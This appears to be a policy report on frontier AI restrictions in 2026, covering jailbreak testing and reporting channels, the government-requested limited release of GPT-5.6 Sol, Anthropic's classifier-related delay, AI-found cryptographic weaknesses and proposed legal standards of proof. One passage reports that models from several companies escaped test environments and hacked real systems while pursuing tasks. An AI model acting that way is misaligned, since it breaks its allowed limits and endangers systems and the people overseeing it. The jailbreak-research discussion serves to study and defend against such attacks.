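FAR.AI's results give some support to officials' fear that Amazon's narrow finding was the first sign of a wider failure. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fields where random attacks succeeded most were also those where the expert's attacks succeeded most, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). Most jailbreaks from random search worked in only one field, while many of the expert's worked in three or more. On these two models, random search found real weak points that a skilled person could exploit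 much more widely.

Fable 5 is a counterexample. Anthropic's reward scheme had produced narrow jailbreaks of it before the shutdown, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in mid-July. That test could not fully settle whether the officials' fear was justified, because Anthropic had added the new classifier by then. UK AISI also made early progress towards a universal jailbreak, so the question was still open.

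A high success rate across many standard attacks is fairly good evidence that broader jailbreaks exist. One narrow success is much weaker evidence, because nearly every model has some narrow jailbreaks, but it is a reason to test related tasks and harder targets before assigning a final CJS level.

### How researchers report jailbreaks

None of these measures helps if the person who finds a jailbreak has nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered specific routes for reporting one. Both run bounty programmes that pay for valid reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit their findings to graders whose criteria are secret. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss a jailbreak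 elsewhere, even after it has been fixed.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, run through HackerOne, is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies, though the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure after the June shutdown, reasoning that the risk from biological weapons is hardly smaller than the cyber risk.

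Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons let a user flag a bad answer but not explain the technique behind it. SpaceXAI gives an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

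Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone suing them. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence, and an outsider couldn't distinguish it from understaffing.

Some secrecy is legitimate, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can respond gives it to attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and object mainly to secrecy without an end date. They propose that researchers keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers immediately. FAR.AI did something similar with its leaderboard. It sent the companies an uncensored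 version before publication, removed the operational details from the public version, and offers the full text to governments and established researchers on request.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, score them by a common standard, alert every affected company and the relevant authorities together, and publish how long repairs take. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond.

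A clearinghouse would have to decide when a jailbreak counts as repaired, which is harder than it is for most software flaws. If a new classifier stops 99% of attempts, publishing the technique could still help people find the variations that get through, but waiting for a perfect repair would mean never publishing. A fixed delay before publication, which the clearinghouse could extend for jailbreaks with a high capability gain, would at least keep the developer from deciding alone.

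## GPT-5.6, a delayed Claude model and cryptography: restriction decisions after Fable 5

On 26 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department let some institutions use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI announced that it would at first release its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only a small group of customers, as the Trump administration had requested. Nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak of the model or an attack that used it, and OpenAI had concluded that the model did not reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

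### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber skills and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have reached that level, after consulting other officials.

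Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would count as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The government's access comes before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the limit was 90 days in the original draft. Under the final text, agencies cannot use these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

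Trump also wanted defenders to benefit from covered models, and told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate.

The classified tests measure only a model's capabilities, which are the first step toward harm, so a high score would not measure the model's safeguards or how much uplift it provides.

The tests were probably not ready in June. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* judged them almost certainly incomplete when Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the Fable 5 decision arbitrary because officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 under the same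 conditions.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: a limit at the government's request

OpenAI published its own evidence in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI placed the model below the Critical threshold for this reason, but conceded that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

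OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures effort, and the announcement does not include the number of jailbreaks found, which would have been better evidence about the safeguards.

The government did not publish its reasons, but it could have made a reasonable case based on uplift. GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, had done far worse than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and Fable 5 was offline. A public release of Sol could therefore have given attackers much more help with exploits than they could get elsewhere, if they got past its safeguards. This is a stronger argument for caution than Amazon's finding, because Amazon's researchers had obtained only answers that other models could also give.

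Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the participants' names with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback, but also that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but it had a strong incentive to agree because the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier.

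CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. According to Quartz (2026), about 20 partners had access in the meantime. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part in the approval process. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The administration approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

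Neither side said publicly what those concerns were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review found a real danger or only delayed a safe product. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and said it should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, complained in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called it an informal licensing regime without consistent rules.

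OpenAI's next major restriction, on Astra in September, began with the company's own findings. Outsiders could compare that decision with a published threshold and a description of the tests, but they could not do this for the government's decision on Sol.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers would have six more weeks to strengthen the protections. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

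Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it improved monitoring and controls. This partly addressed the danger that a model takes unauthorised actions even when its user has no harmful intent, whereas better misuse classifiers help against people who want to attack someone. Over the summer, models from several companies had escaped from their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing a task.

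The evidence for the delay concerned the safeguards, and Anthropic assessed that evidence itself. In the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei gives no error rates and does not define the standard that the classifiers missed. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have "employee-like access" to the company's models, so they may be able to check the claim, but Johnson does not report any conclusion from them.

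The admission is fairly credible because it cost Anthropic sales and exposed a weakness in its product. It also served a political purpose, since Amodei wanted other developers to follow the example and suggested that Congress empower a federal centre to decide when companies must pause training. Even if the classifiers needed work, the same delay may not be right for every company.

Anthropic acted without proof that anyone could exploit the gap. Unlike the weakness in Fable 5's classifiers, this one was found before release, so the company could fix it without withdrawing a product from users. A developer can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence before a release than a government should need to withdraw a model already in use.

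The delay protects people only from what the new models would add, and a competitor could release an equally capable model in the meantime.

### The cryptography findings

Days later, the restriction applied to a piece of knowledge. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

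Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published in July 2026, describes an attack that Mythos Preview helped find on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in everyday use. The December findings concerned algorithms that people rely on now, which the companies did not name.

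The public learned about the problem in pieces. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, give the sequence:

- On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical. The joint statement later described this work as unrelated to the weaknesses in current cryptography.
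- On 2 December, the NSA called for an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies supported the call. The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
- On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their findings, and the White House publicised their statement.

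Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply in the meantime, while cybersecurity shares rose. A US official told people that their bank accounts were safe and that they did not need to hoard food.

Upgrading cryptography can be urgent even without an immediate threat, because organisations need years to replace it. Suppose an attack becomes practical in six years, an organisation needs four years to switch, and its messages have to stay secret for five years. An eavesdropper could record a message just before the switch and read it two years later, three years too early. These figures are invented, and the example applies only if the weaknesses affect encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

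Outsiders have little evidence for judging the findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and "valid" and agreed that it posed no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed his organisation. His confirmation adds some support to the companies' claims, but no independent cryptographer can repeat the work. When Anthropic withheld details of unpatched flaws in April, it published hashes so that people could later check its claims, but the joint statement contains nothing similar.

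The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also began strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Press reports said the NSA had asked AI companies to pause research into breaking encryption. The agency disputed this, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The joint statement does not mention such a request, so the public record does not establish what the agency asked for.

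A pause would prevent American laboratories from producing further dangerous knowledge, but they would also discover fewer weaknesses before their adversaries did. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, her argument is stronger, because a third laboratory with comparable models could probably find them too, and secrecy would gain defenders little time.

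The stronger safeguards can also hinder legitimate research. The companies write that cryptographic systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Academic cryptographers make many of those attempts, and a commercial model that refuses to help with attacks will refuse these researchers too, unless the companies give them verified access.

### How much proof a restriction needs

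No statute specified how much evidence any of these decisions required. Lawmakers and others have proposed several answers. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. California passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, the same year. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposed federal rules based on a common hazard scale.

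| Rule or proposal | What triggers action | Who carries the burden of proof | Is an uplift comparison required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | A score on classified cyber tests | The NSA director decides; the order sets no standard of proof | Unknown, because the tests are secret |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer finds a serious risk unacceptable | The developer, which must justify its conclusion | No set comparison, though added help to attackers is part of the risk |
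| SB 53 | A developer's size and computing power trigger reporting duties; no finding of risk blocks a release | The developer must report; the state must prove violations | Partly, through an exclusion for public information |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | The government, in court | None in the published summaries |
| Hazard-scale framework | The model's level on the scale | Not stated; government sets the levels and examiners check safeguards | Not stated |

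Under the EU Code, the developer must define risk levels in advance, assess the model against them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add protections or restrict, delay or withdraw the model. The developer reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this structure, with risk levels for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

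Under the Code, a developer can skip some steps, such as independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks a full assessment has already found acceptable. For a model to qualify, its developer must foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no change in the model or its safeguards that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

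This rule resembles the marginal-risk argument but is much stricter. A developer cannot qualify by pointing to a competitor's dangerous model, because the model used for comparison must have acceptable risk. A series of small increases in capability would not qualify either.

SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them for violations. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is unusual in excluding information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The exclusion therefore covers information found in a textbook, but not information available only from another chatbot. Anthropic's main argument in June, that Kimi K2.7 could produce the same results as Fable 5, would not meet this exclusion.

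Compliance with these texts is weak evidence of safety. METR (2025) wrote a sample safety framework for developers, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, and said it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

Anthropic's draft bill would require the most proof from the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that registered evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report any such risk to Commerce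 within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge before it could block the model.

The word "imminent" would exclude most of the evidence that developers act on. The planning trial on Claude Opus 4 measured how much a model could help, but not whether anyone was about to use it. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would almost certainly have failed the imminence test, and so would the classifier problem that led Anthropic, six weeks after the draft became public, to delay its own models.

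Anthropic can fairly answer that a company needs less proof to restrain itself than a government needs to compel it. A judge would also protect developers from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after June. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now, and that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill Trahan co-wrote. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that people treat a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft.

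Other proposals put the burden on developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Either rule would let officials treat missing evidence as a reason to act, so a developer would no longer benefit when nobody had tested a danger properly.

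The hazard-scale proposal goes further by having the government define danger. Standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

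The proposal compares this scale with existing categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The comparison is useful because it separates how dangerous something is from how well its owner protects it. But a closed model adds less risk once attackers can download an equally capable one, while a pathogen remains just as dangerous when another laboratory acquires it. A fixed scale would stop risk from building up through many small releases, but it would sometimes restrict skills that anyone can already get. The agencies would have to choose between preventing that buildup and avoiding such restrictions, and the proposal gives no method for choosing.

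### Secret tests and published ones

The White House said in early August that it had completed the voluntary arrangement on time, but it did not publish the arrangement. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the tests and the threshold are classified, but that the order does not classify the arrangement. An official said that even if the arrangement was unclassified, the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

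There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Published questions could end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI feared had happened with ExploitBench. A realistic test may also contain unpatched flaws or resemble classified systems, in which case publishing it would show attackers what to try.

These reasons are much weaker for the threshold and the procedure. Officials can share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", so the companies with the most reason to stay just below it may know where it is, while mainly the public and smaller developers do not. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know which models the arrangement covers or who the trusted partners are. A start-up without this information cannot plan a release, and a large company that receives early access gains an advantage that outsiders cannot examine.

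Publishing the tests would let researchers identify flawed ones, such as a test that every model passes or one that measures a harmless skill. It would also make it harder for officials to treat a company they dislike more severely than its competitors, as many people suspected they had done with the Fable 5 order.

The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish most of what outsiders need. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private but publishes every result and the method behind it. The NSA could similarly disclose the types of task, the threshold, the comparison models and the score of each model it designates. For the cryptography findings, even naming the affected algorithm might show attackers where to look, so a longer period of secrecy is easier to justify, provided the companies eventually release enough for independent cryptographers to check the work.
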